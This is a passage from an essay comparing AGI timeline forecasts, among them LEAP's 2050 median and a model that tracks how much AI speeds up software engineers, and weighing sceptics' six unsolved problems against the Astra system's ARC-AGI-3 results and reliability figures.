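Other forecasts seem wildly inconsistent because they define AGI differently or not at all. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether the prediction "AGI 2027" can be scored, compares several. That prediction, from the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, does not define AGI. In April and May 2026, LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, gave a median of 2050 for AGI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

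Benaich grades his forecasts a year later. Lee reports that Benaich counted two of the previous edition's ten forecasts as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But he will have trouble grading his forecast about AGI without a definition of the term.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use a more detailed model to forecast a narrower target, the point when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Their preferred method tracks how much AI speeds up those engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and three successive doublings of that gain bring their speed to 2, 3 and then 5 times the original. They estimate how long a doubling takes and extend the trend. In August their forecast dates moved slightly earlier.

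A system could meet that target and still be poor at much else that people do. The forecasters chose it because AI that automates AI research could speed up all later progress, including progress toward broader systems. In this model, a gain in coding matters more than a gain in breadth, so a detector that worked well in ten more industries would not change the forecast.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and forecasters with excellent records on geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is some reason to suspect that LEAP's forecast of 2050 is too late. But a forecaster can underestimate benchmark scores over 18 months and still be right that the last few abilities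 will take a long time.

### Six problems that sceptics say remain

Some sceptics ignore trends and judge how far away AGI is by the problems that remain unsolved. In one version of this argument, AGI requires solving six problems: planning that splits a task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones; learning continually after training ends; learning from video; learning from few examples; generalising to unfamiliar situations; and reliability. Its proponents argue that language models have made no progress on any of them, and that AGI is therefore very unlikely within the next five to ten years.

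The claim about generalisation no longer stands, because Astra worked out the unstated rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra also planned ahead. ARC Prize found ordered sequences of actions in its notes, and for more complicated games Astra wrote small software libraries, with separate programs for separate parts of the problem. These plans are short compared with the plans people make in their working lives, but the claim of "no progress" is plainly wrong.

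Learning from few examples is a more mixed case, since Astra learned each game quickly but only after vast amounts of training.

Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work showed that reliability has improved less than benchmark scores suggest. OpenAI puts Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%. TNW reports that the figure in the launch post briefly changed to 2%, then changed back. An error rate of a few percent may be acceptable for a first draft but not for a medical dose.

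Other systems, such as Dreamer 4, still do most of the learning from video. Continual learning in the sceptics' sense is also unsolved, because leading models mostly keep new information in notes rather than updating their weights. Anomaly detectors were ahead in this respect, since HTM and Anodot's models keep learning as readings arrive. But they only have to track what is normal in one stream, whereas a general system would have to keep learning facts and skills for years without losing the ones it had.
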